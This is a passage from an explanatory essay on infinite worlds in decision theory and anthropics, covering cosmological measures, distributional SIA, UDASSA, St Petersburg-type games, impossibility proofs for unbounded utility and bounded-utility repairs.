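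All such cutoffs have a stranger problem. In the model with doubling pockets, suppose an experimenter in each new pocket tosses a fair coin and puts a volunteer to sleep, for one minute on heads and eleven minutes on tails. Before falling asleep, each volunteer gives both results a probability of 1/2. But by any cutoff time, 1,024 times as many volunteers have woken from short naps as from long ones. So on waking, each volunteer should be almost certain that the coin landed heads, even though everyone eventually wakes up and could have predicted this change of mind.

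Cosmologists know this as the Guth–Vanchurin paradox. Freivogel argues that common sense and the cutoff can be reconciled if time actually ends at the cutoff, because people who sleep longer are then more likely to miss their waking. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) replies that a cutoff measure doesn't require time to end. On that view, the cutoff is only a way of defining probabilities, but waking up then has to count as evidence about how a fair coin landed. Both answers are uncomfortable, though the second at least doesn't treat a method for calculating probabilities as a physical end of time.

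### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Cosmologists have not settled on a measure since then. Janssen still calls the problem unsolved, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) says that different measures lead to widely varying predictions, with no unique way to choose between them. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) agrees that the problem isn't fully solved, but says that most approaches reach similar conclusions. In the model it studies, every region ends in the same kind of vacuum, so the measures' predictions have fewer ways to differ.

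Different methods of counting can give different answers even to a simple question about the same physics. Guleryuz (2026), in *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship*, considers a conjectured limit on how long inflation can last, and asks what fraction of the volume where inflation has ended exceeded that limit. If inflation is eternal, the fraction approaches one under both the scale-factor cutoff and a cutoff based on the total volume in which inflation has ended. A third method considers only histories in which inflation ends everywhere, and gives a fraction close to zero if the limit is long enough. This method can also accept a model because of histories that almost never happen. On a perfectly flat energy landscape, for example, the chance that inflation ends everywhere may be smaller than the rate of violations the test allows.

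*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) compares this with statistical mechanics, which also assigns probabilities to states that nobody can check individually. The laws of motion in statistical mechanics single out a measure, and experiments on many similar systems confirm it, but no law singles out a measure for cosmological parameters, and nobody can sample other universes.

Some physicists think the problem counts against the theory. Dorr and Arntzenius quote Paul Steinhardt, who argues that adding a measure amounts to admitting that inflation doesn't predict anything by itself. Max Tegmark takes the problem as a sign that physics must do without infinite space and time. Dorr and Arntzenius disagree with both, arguing that a world doesn't have to have a unique simple measure, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the world is finite.

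Their compromise also explains why cosmologists can discard the proper-time cutoff without discarding inflation. Suppose a theory has two equally simple measures. One gives our observations a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other gives them 10⁻³. With equal weights, the theory gives them a probability of

1/2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ + 1/2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1/2,000.

So the bad measure only halves the theory's probability, and almost all of what remains goes to the good measure. Our observations would count strongly against a theory only if every simple measure made them extremely improbable. This is a sensible description of what cosmologists do, but it makes theories of infinite worlds hard to refute. If one measure fails, a defender can look for another, and only the vague penalty for complexity limits the search.

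Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend the assumption that we are typical but leave aside the choice of measure. They argue that you should make predictions as if you were drawn at random from all the observer-instants (observers at a single instant) that share your subjective state, meaning everything you currently believe about yourself and your surroundings. If a theory allows several possible universes, they multiply the probability of each by the number of matching observer-instants in it. They then compare theories by ordinary Bayesian updating.

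Matching on everything you believe avoids SSA's question of who counts as an observer. It also lets people in the same world rightly make different predictions, as in an example from Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin. A universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows which kind they live in. An astronomer should assign a probability of 1/2 to living in a large civilization, because half of all astronomers do. An ordinary citizen should assign a higher probability, because most citizens live in large civilizations.

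Azhar and colleagues argue for typicality mainly on the grounds that it maximizes the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. This is persuasive in a finite universe, but in an infinite one the "fraction of observers" is undefined without a measure, and the choice of measure determines which observers count as typical. They expect their principles to carry over once the measure problem is solved, but the principles don't help solve it.

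### Distributional SIA

A measure assigns shares within a single infinite world but doesn't determine how to compare that world with others. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives a general formula, in which the prior weight of being a particular observer is the probability of their world multiplied by a number μ. SIA sets μ to one for every observer, and SSA sets it to one divided by the number of observers in the world, but neither choice works when the world is infinite.

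Armstrong's distributional SIA uses shares where ordinary SIA uses a headcount. Suppose a world contains N observers, and you are equally likely to be any of them. Once you learn which one you are, you will have learned something that had a probability of 1/N. SIA multiplies the world's prior by N, which cancels this in advance. Now suppose that the observers fall into types with unequal shares q₁, q₂ and so on. You have probability q₁ of being the first type, and if you are, you will have learned something that had probability q₁. The average probability of what you learn is therefore q₁² + q₂² + …, and distributional SIA multiplies the world's prior by

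1/(q₁² + q₂² + …).

For N equal shares, this also equals N. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. The result is finite for every world, even one with infinitely many observers, because at least one share must be positive.

Infinite Sleeping Beauty shows how it works. There are infinitely many galaxies, each with two rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a copy of Beauty wakes in room 1 of every galaxy, and on tails, a copy wakes in both rooms of every galaxy. Ordinary SIA can't compare these two infinite worlds, but distributional SIA can if it takes the room number as the type:

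- On heads, the shares are 1 and 0, so the factor is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.
- On tails, the shares are 1/2 and 1/2, so the factor is 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2.

Tails gets twice the weight of heads, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3, as in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. This credence would hardly change if one galaxy in a trillion had only a single copy even on tails.

The result depends on using room numbers as the types. If every copy of Beauty counts as the same type, both factors are 1 and the probability of heads is 1/2. Splitting the types more finely makes no difference if they split in the same way in both worlds, because the extra factor cancels. Suppose, however, that on tails each room also has one of ten equally common pictures on the wall, while on heads there are none. If types are also distinguished by picture, there are 20 equal types on tails and one on heads, and Beauty's credence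 in heads falls to 1/21. One proposal is to define types by everything the observers will ever experience, so that differences nobody could notice don't matter. This doesn't settle how fine the distinctions should be.

The shares also depend on the choice of measure. In Infinite Sleeping Beauty, they come from averaging over galaxies in an ever larger region, which is the method of growing spheres. If the types in Uneven Road are "west" and "east", that method gives shares of 100/101 and 1/101 and a factor of about 1.02, while counting equal numbers of houses gives a factor of 2. The disagreement about measures therefore affects how probable Uneven Road is compared with other theories, as well as where you are likely to live if it is true.

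The weight also depends on whether you apply the factor before or after you account for an observation. Suppose a world has three types with shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and you observe something that only the last two types see. If you apply the factor first, it is 8/3, and the observation then halves the weight to 4/3. If you first exclude the type that doesn't match and then apply the factor to the two equal types that remain, the weight is 2. The two methods agree when averaged over what you might observe but can differ in any particular case, whereas with ordinary SIA the order never matters.

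Distributional SIA can still diverge across worlds. If world n has a prior proportional to 1/n² and contains n types with equal shares, its factor is n, and the total is infinite, as it was for ordinary SIA. This can be prevented by limiting the number of types, or by requiring every world to have at least one type whose share is no smaller than some fixed ε. Under the second requirement, the sum of squares is at least ε², so no factor can exceed 1/ε², which is a million when ε = 0.001. The total is then finite for every proper prior, but ε is itself a cutoff, and the theory doesn't determine how small it should be.

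Distributional SIA doesn't make an infinite universe certain. Repeating a finite universe forever doesn't change its factor if you treat exact duplicates as one type, but the factor can grow if you treat them as different types. Anyone using the rule has to decide how to treat duplicates in advance, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

### Weighting observers by program length

The growing-regions method treats all the houses in Chessboard alike, which requires giving up countable additivity. UDASSA keeps countable additivity by giving some observers more weight than others. Its name combines "universal distribution", the universal prior's way of favouring short programs, with "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observer-moments.

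An observer can be weighted by the computer programs that output their current experience. Such a program can, for example, describe the laws of a universe and then specify where in that universe to look. Each program of ℓ bits contributes 2⁻ˡ, and the observer's weight is the sum of these contributions. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most one. The total weight is therefore finite however many observers exist, and it can be normalized without a cutoff.

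For example, in a simplified version of Chessboard, the houses are numbered along a spiral that starts at some particular house, and the program describes a location by giving its number. The number needs a code that shows where it ends. One such code writes the number in binary and puts one zero in front for each digit after the first, so 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 00101.

| House numbers | Bits needed | Weight of each house | Total weight |
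|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The totals continue to halve, so they sum to one. Each step along the spiral changes the colour, so every row after the first contains equal numbers of black and white houses. If house 1 is black, the credence in a black house is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the numbering starts next door, that credence is 1/4, even though only the code has changed.

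The full theory adds up the contributions of all programs, so no single numbering fully determines the weights, but they still depend on the choice of programming language. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through a translator. If the translators between two languages take at most c bits, no observer's weight can differ between them by more than a factor of 2ᶜ, which is about a thousand for c = 10 and about 10³⁰ for c = 100. This bound is fixed for any two languages, but it has no upper limit across all languages, and nothing in physics determines which language is right.

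People who use such priors for prediction usually reply that enough evidence will outweigh any fixed factor. This works when the evidence keeps favouring one hypothesis over another, but exact duplicates have the same evidence for as long as they remain duplicates. The language therefore determines the probability that you are one duplicate rather than the other, and you can't learn anything that corrects it without ceasing to be a duplicate.

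One advantage of UDASSA is that it doesn't make a theory more probable just because its universe is larger. Picking out one of N observers takes about log₂ N extra bits, which gives each a weight of about 1/N. An infinite universe with simple laws can have a substantial probability without becoming certain. UDASSA also turns Dorr and Arntzenius's compromise into an exact formula. In Uneven Road, some programs locate you by counting houses from the wall and others by measuring distance. Both kinds contribute, and shorter programs get more weight.

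Your weight depends on how easy you are to find, which is the hardest part of this approach to accept. A person in a house next to a landmark can have far more weight than an exact duplicate in an ordinary house, although neither can see any difference. Tomasik considers an approach of this kind, inspired by Ray Solomonoff's work on universal priors, as a way to avoid sliding into solipsism, but finds that it has counterintuitive consequences of its own.

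## Infinite and undefined expected utility

Weighting observers by program length keeps the total probability finite, however many observers there are. Expected utility can still diverge, because utility can grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than four dollars, and someone who pays $1,000 for a ticket has only a 1 in 512 chance of making a profit.

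The problem can be shown using only finite sums. Suppose the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing if they all land tails. Only n prizes remain, so this truncated game has an expected value of n dollars. The full game always pays at least as much and sometimes pays more, so it should be worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alan Hájek and Harris Nover take this as a principled reason to pay any finite price. The truncated game's value grows much more slowly than its largest prize. With 100 tosses, the game is worth $100, although its largest prize is about 10³⁰ dollars.

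In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If the utility of 2ⁿ dollars is n, for example, the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. But raising the prizes to 2^(2ⁿ) dollars makes their utilities 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. Only a limit on utility would keep the expected utility finite for every choice of prizes, so modern versions state the prizes directly in units of utility.

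The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is lying, since no bank could cover all the prizes. That is probably true, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the offer is genuine makes the expected utility infinite. Expected utility theory then assigns the same infinite value to a 99 per cent chance of playing with a 1 per cent chance of ruin as to a 1 per cent chance of playing with a 99 per cent chance of ruin.

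### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek devised the Pasadena game in 2004. The coin works as before, but the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the sum is ln 2, or about 0.69. As shown earlier, placing two negative terms after each positive one halves it. Placing two positive terms before each negative one raises it by half:

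1. Write S for the original sum, so S = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2.
2. Halve every term and put zeros in between: 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + … = S/2.
3. Add the two lines term by term. The result is 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … = 3S/2.

Without the zeros, step 3 has the same terms as the original sum, but with two positive terms before each negative one. Its sum is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. A ticket that costs 0.9 units is therefore worth buying if the terms are added in the second order, but not if they are added in the first.

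Nover and Hájek have a good reply to the proposal that we sum the payoffs in the order of the coin tosses. Suppose someone writes each possible payoff and its condition on a card, drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The cards still describe the same game. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that its trouble with the game is that it gives several conflicting answers. Even if so, the theory needs a reason to prefer one order, and the player doesn't care about the order of the tosses, which is all the coin provides.

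The Altadena game adds one unit to every payoff of the Pasadena game, so it is better however the coin lands. But comparing expected utilities doesn't favour it, because the terms of either game's expectation can add up to anything, depending on the order in which they are summed. Nor does the comparison favour the Petrograd game, which adds a dollar to every St Petersburg prize, because both expectations are infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats these pairs as tests for any replacement of the standard theory.

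### The same sums with populations

A totalist judges a world by adding up the welfare of everyone in it. Suppose a world has n people with probability 6/(π²n²), as in the earlier example, and each life has a welfare of 1. The expected total is

6/π² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) = ∞.

The infinite sum that left SIA without a posterior in this case arises here even if we leave self-locating evidence aside, because the number of lives now measures how much is at stake. A totalist who maximizes expected welfare should therefore give up a guaranteed world of a billion happy people for this prospect, although it has a 61 per cent chance of producing just one person. If we ignored all worlds above some size, the expected total would reach a billion only if we still included population sizes more than 700 million digits long.

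If lives are good (welfare 1) in worlds with an odd number of people and equally bad (welfare −1) in worlds with an even number, the expected total becomes 6/π² times the Pasadena sum. This is about 0.42 if we add the worlds in order of size, about 0.63 if two odd worlds come before each even one, and about −0.07 if five even worlds follow each odd one. So even whether this prospect is better than an empty world depends on the order.

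A third prospect has 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, again with good lives for odd n and bad lives for even n. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and reordering can't make it converge, because its terms never shrink.

| Prospect | Good worlds alone | Bad worlds alone | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| n people with probability 6/(π²n²), all lives good | ∞ | 0 | ∞ in every order |
| The same, but lives are bad when n is even | ∞ | −∞ | any value, depending on the order |
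| 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, lives bad when n is even | ∞ | −∞ | no finite value in any order |

The second and third prospects both involve infinity minus infinity. In the second, the terms shrink towards zero, and each order of summation that converges gives a definite but arbitrary number. In the third, the terms don't shrink towards zero, so no order converges. A repair that chooses a privileged order could therefore give the second prospect a value but not the third. Baker makes this point with an "Alternating St Petersburg Game", for which decision theory gives no guidance even if we restrict the order of summation.

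Subtracting one act's infinite expectation from another's to see which act is better also gives infinity minus infinity, even if both acts have only good outcomes.

### When everyone's prospects are the same

Evaluating a prospect by what it offers each person might avoid the need for totals. Goodsell (2020) tests this idea in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, using a principle called Anteriority. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good overall if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, if they exist, the same chance of each level of welfare.

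Suppose God tosses a coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses, n. God then presses a red or a blue button, each with probability 1/2. The blue button will create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. You must choose which button will also create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. All these lives will be good.

If you choose red, there will be 2ⁿ people whichever button God presses. If you choose blue, there will be nobody half the time and 2ⁿ⁺¹ people the other half. Every possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so Anteriority makes your choice a matter of indifference. But the probabilities of the different population sizes are:

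| People created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter on red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Jupiter on blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The rows also match for every larger population. Red replaces a half chance of nobody with a half chance of two happy people, so it is better. Goodsell therefore rejects Anteriority. Oddly, this means that what someone does on Saturn affects which choice you should make on Jupiter, although the two planets never interact.

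The number of people doesn't have to vary. In another of Goodsell's examples, Ann and Bob each face a St Petersburg game for welfare. Under the first prospect, both get 2ⁿ, so the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹. Under the second, one of them, chosen by a fair coin, gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ and the other gets 2. Each person has a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, and so on, under either prospect, yet the second total is always two units higher. This couldn't happen with finite expectations, because the expected total would equal the sum of Ann's and Bob's expectations, which are the same under both prospects.

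Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the conflict doesn't depend on enormous benefits for any one person. Each guest in an infinite hotel can win at most one cake. The guests form a red team and a blue team, each divided into cohorts numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., with 2^(n²) people in cohort n. In the first game, one coin picks a team, and everyone in that team's cohort n gets a cake if a second coin first lands heads on toss n. In the second game, both teams play, but cohort n wins only if the first heads comes on toss n + 1, so nobody wins if it comes on the first toss.

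Everyone in cohort n has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of a cake in either game, but the first game always produces more cakes. For example, if the first heads comes on toss 2, the first game feeds 16 people and the second feeds 4. Hong and Russell derive a general conflict between improving every person's prospects and choosing what is sure to turn out better. Their assumptions are weak enough to cover many theories that reject totalism or expected utility, so giving up either view may not avoid the conflict.

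### A prospect that no outcome can match

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that no extension of the utility scale with infinite numbers gives the St Petersburg game a value, although extending the scale is an obvious response if the game has infinite expected utility. Its example is a gambler called Lin, who values every dollar equally and prefers one prospect to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

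The truncated games show that Lin values the St Petersburg game above every finite sum. But the game always pays a finite sum, so if Lin owned something worth more than all finite sums, such as a priceless painting, keeping it would certainly turn out better than exchanging it for the game. The game is therefore worth more than each finite sum and less than anything worth more than all of them. No outcome could lie in between, so none is exactly as good as the game.

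A one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and if no coin has that value, we can imagine one. Russell and Isaacs call the general idea the Extended Outcome Principle. It requires that we could add imaginary outcomes and extend a person's preferences to them so that every prospect is exactly as good as some outcome, while keeping those preferences risk-neutral and consistent with dominance. Lin's preferences violate this principle, so we can't imagine the missing outcome here as we could the coin. Adding hyperreal or surreal numbers doesn't help, because each infinite number among them exceeds every prize in the game.

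So far this problem affects only theorists, since Lin can still rank the game against any guaranteed payoff. But suppose she holds a ticket, A, for one St Petersburg game, and a stranger offers to exchange it for $100 plus a ticket, B, for a separate game with the same rules. The round trip costs $50. Lin regards B plus $50 as better than A, so she sets off.

On the stranger's porch, she learns that B has paid $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved, so she values it above any finite sum, including $116. She goes home with A and without the $50. Any other result for B would have had the same effect. She has followed a strategy that leaves her $50 worse off than staying at home, however the coins land. (If she didn't prefer B plus $50 to A, she would prefer A plus $50 to B, and the same story would work with the tickets swapped.)

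Lin could foresee this and stay at home, but in a slightly different case foresight does not prevent a loss. Suppose the stranger is coming to her, will reveal how A turned out, and will then offer her B in return for A plus $100. Lin knows that she will accept, since B will still be unresolved. She now prefers keeping A and losing $50 to ending up with B minus $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have attended the meeting and refused the trade.

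### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to her violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or countably infinite set of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. If prospect B is at least as good as prospect A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one of the events, then B is strictly better overall.

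Lin prefers ticket B given any particular result of ticket A, and prefers A given any particular result of B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

This resembles the failures of conglomerability described earlier, in which every possible observation would move a probability in the same direction. Those failures came from probabilities that weren't countably additive, whereas Lin's are, and her problem comes entirely from the size of the prizes.

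When the number of events is finite, the principle is equivalent to Savage's Sure Thing Principle, given standard background assumptions. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting Savage's version apply to infinitely many events too. People who violate either version can end up with dominated strategies and can pay to avoid free information. They also reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do. Learning the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers is ordinary, since even looking out of a window can have infinitely many possible results.

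Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that rational people needn't avoid dominated options in infinite cases. One of their reasons is that every option may be dominated by another, as when someone has to name a number and gets that many dollars. Russell and Isaacs reply that Lin can stay at home, a strategy that nothing dominates. Their other reason is that a person can't control their future choices, so two reasonable choices at different times may combine badly. That reason applies equally to finite cases, so it can't justify keeping Savage's principle while rejecting the countable one.

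That makes it hard to draw the line at finite cases, but it could also be reason to doubt both versions. Russell and Isaacs say they are unsure what to think. The principle rules out preferences in which value keeps doubling without end, and some of those preferences look harmless. Methuselah might value any nonzero chance of extra years at more than a dollar, provided the number of years is large enough for that chance. That seems perfectly reasonable, but with such preferences he would stake any finite lifespan on a suitable St Petersburg game.

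### Christiano's impossibility proofs

The computer scientist Paul Christiano gives a proof that doesn't mention utilities at all. It uses only a relation "A < B", meaning that B is better than A, between lotteries. A lottery here assigns probabilities to outcomes. Christiano assumes three things:

- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline X₀ and an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such that an even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀, and an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome is always better than the current one.
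- Dominance: if you replace every part of a lottery, keeping its probability, with something better, the whole lottery gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

For a totalist, X₀ could be an empty world, and X₁, X₂ and X₃ could be worlds with 3, 9 and 27 happy people. An even chance of X₃ or X₀ has an expected total of 13.5 happy people, which is better than the 9 in X₂.

The proof takes four steps:

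1. Let L be the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Replace each outcome in L with an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome in the sequence. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L.
3. Work out the new probabilities. X₁ now comes only from the old X₀, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. X₂ comes only from the old X₁, so its probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. Half of everything goes to X₀.
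4. The new lottery is therefore L itself, so L < L, which contradicts antisymmetry.

The proof doesn't assume that every pair of lotteries is comparable, or that "better than" is transitive. Anyone who accepts the first two assumptions must reject dominance for infinite lotteries. Christiano's second result makes it much less attractive to defend that rejection by regarding all infinitely good prospects as incomparable.

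It assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, and it needs only a weaker form of dominance, which compares a lottery with a single fixed outcome X. If every part of the lottery is better than X, then the whole lottery is better than X, and the same holds for worse.

Suppose a lottery gives 1 happy person with probability 1/2, 3 wretched people with probability 1/4, 9 happy people with probability 1/8, 27 wretched people with probability 1/16, and so on. Each happy life counts for +1 and each wretched life for −1. Compare the lottery with an empty world:

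- Group the outcomes in pairs from the start. The first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the second contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is negative too. Each pair, taken as a lottery of its own, is worse than an empty world, so the whole lottery is worse.
- Now leave the first outcome by itself and pair the rest. The first outcome contributes +1/2, the next pair contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = +3/8, and every later pair is positive. Each part is better than an empty world, so the whole lottery is better.

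Both groupings describe the same lottery. The arithmetic only illustrates the result, which needs just the comparisons between the pairs and the baseline.

Christiano also replaces weak dominance with an indifference principle, under which a mixture of lotteries that are each exactly as good as X must be exactly as good as X. If the payoffs are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, then pairing them from the first payoff makes each pair worth zero, so the whole lottery should be worth zero. Pairing them from the second payoff also makes each pair worth zero but leaves out the first payoff, so the lottery should be worth as much as a 1/2 chance of winning 2. The expected value is again the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, bracketed in two ways.

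### Which assumption to reject

Antisymmetry is the least promising candidate for rejection. Without it, each of two lotteries could be better than the other, so "better than" could no longer guide a choice between them.

Rejecting unbounded utilities is mathematically the simplest solution, but it conflicts with views that many people hold for other reasons. Vann McGee observed that if utility had a limit, there would be some future date after which a thousand years of complete happiness mattered less to us than a chocolate bar today. A limit is even harder for totalists to accept, because on their view doubling the number of happy people always doubles the total. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism use expected value and are therefore "reckless" about creating good lives, meaning that a gamble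 with any chance of success, however tiny, is worth taking if it could create enough of them. Limiting only how good or only how bad things can get would block the second result, but a one-sided limit is hard to justify, and the first proof works for good outcomes alone, or for bad ones with the comparisons reversed.

Someone who rejects dominance could say that it holds only for prospects whose value lies within the range of their possible outcomes. Every St Petersburg prize is worse than the game, so a rule that evaluates the game by its prizes will fail there. This is a reasonable diagnosis of the first proof, since rules that work for finite lotteries often need changing for infinite ones. It is less convincing for the second proof. If a friend offered to tell you which pair of outcomes contained the result, you would know in advance that the news would make you wish you had declined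 the lottery under one grouping, and glad you had accepted it under the other.

The best reply questions the proofs' assumption that people need preferences over every possible assignment of probabilities. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that we can combine two lotteries by tossing a coin between them, but not that we can combine infinitely many. A totalist could therefore keep unbounded utilities and consider only prospects whose expected total is finite even when every bad life is counted as a good one, so that nothing cancels. For example, if the probability of n people is proportional to 1/n³, the expected population is about 1.4.

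A finite mixture of prospects that meet this restriction also has a finite expectation. Ordinary updating preserves the restriction too, because learning that an event of positive probability has happened can multiply the expectation by at most one over that probability. But a countably infinite mixture can violate it. For example, a certainty of n happy people is acceptable for every n, but mixing these certainties with probabilities 6/(π²n²) produces the infinite expectation we started with.

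The reply removes the contradiction by making the lotteries in Christiano's proofs unavailable, but it doesn't explain why nobody should ever face them. Restricting people to lotteries with finitely many outcomes doesn't explain this either. A parent deciding how to raise a child may influence what the child does in any of infinitely many later situations. Even if the child always chooses between finite lotteries, the parent faces an infinite mixture of them.

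Requiring a finite expectation is less restrictive, but it lets a person's values limit what they may believe. Two people with the same evidence about the size of the universe could be entitled to different credences because only one of them is a totalist. A totalist would also have to give every hypothesis with a heavy enough tail a credence of exactly zero, as with the ban on priors that have an infinite expected number of observers. Favouring simple hypotheses doesn't produce such credences by itself. Peter de Blanc proved that under a universal prior, expected utility diverges for a wide class of unbounded utility functions.

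## Proposed repairs to expected utility theory

To stop expected utilities from diverging, we could cap the utilities, change the probabilities, or compare prospects without adding up infinitely many terms. To compare these repairs, we count one happy life as one unit of welfare and measure the outcomes of the St Petersburg and Pasadena games in these units.

### Bounded utility

Suppose a world of n happy people has utility

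U(n) = n/(n + K), where K = 10¹⁰.

Every extra person raises the utility, but it never reaches one. Ten billion people bring it halfway there.

If utility is bounded, every expected utility is finite. If the probability that there are n people is 6/(π²n²), the expected total welfare is infinite, but the expected utility is about 14/K, the same as for a guaranteed world of about 14 people. If bad lives reduce utility in the same way that good lives raise it, prospects that mix good and bad worlds also have a finite expected utility that does not depend on the order of summation. Christiano's impossibility proofs do not apply to bounded utilities because they assume unbounded outcomes, and a bound is compatible with the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

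The drawback is that the value of saving someone depends on how many other people there are. With n others, saving one person adds about K/(n + K)² to the utility. This is 1/(4K) if n is 10¹⁰ and 1/(10,201K) if n is 10¹², so saving someone adds about 2,550 times less utility in the larger population. The effect is the same whether the others live nearby, in another galaxy or in the distant past.

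Saving someone is still better than not saving them, but remote people can reverse a choice that involves risk:

| People elsewhere | Utility gained by saving 10 billion for certain | Expected utility gained from a 60% chance of saving 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 10¹² | 0.000097 | 0.000171 |

On this view, the certain rescue is better if nobody lives elsewhere, but the gamble is better if a trillion people live in a galaxy we can never reach. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty can't become trivial just because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

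They also show that a bound can favour long shots. In their example, historians in a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. An act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real may then be better than one that helps everyone alive only if it isn't, because help adds more utility to a worse world. The function U has a similar effect. Suppose the population is either 10¹⁰ or 10¹², with a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is 10¹⁰. Saving one person only if it is 10¹⁰ is then worth about two and a half times as much as saving one person only if it is 10¹².

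A defender can choose a larger K, which reduces the influence of remote people but makes tiny chances of vast populations more important. If K is 10³⁰, it makes almost no difference whether the remaining population is 10¹⁰ or 10¹², but a one in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10³⁰ people is worth about as much as saving five billion people for certain.

*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) gives another argument against bounding utility. Suppose there are 100 billion groups of three people. You can save one person in each group for certain, or toss a single coin and save everyone if it lands heads. For one group alone, a half chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain. But for all the groups together, the certain rescue has a utility of about 0.91 and the gamble only about 0.48. Goodsell finds this reversal bizarre. It seems less bizarre given that a single coin decides every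 group's fate, so the gamble has an even chance of leaving nobody alive.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem isn't specific to expected utility. In their story, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

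Every theory of how to value prospects must respond in one of three ways:

- A timid theory rejects some trade, however large the prize becomes and however small the loss of probability.
- A reckless theory gives up any guaranteed finite good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A non-transitive theory accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

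Someone who applies the function U to years of life is timid and stops after 13 trades, with a 98.7 per cent chance of ten trillion years. That looks sensible, but timidity looks worse in other cases. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. Changing the prize so that it saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 otherwise seems a clear improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. In some cases like this, a timid theory implies that the final prospect is not better than the first, and so that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

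A bounded utility function can also make a person extremely averse to risk. Suppose ten billion happy years are already close enough to the upper bound, and the person faces a coin toss. They will refuse to raise the prize for heads from 10¹⁰ happy years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

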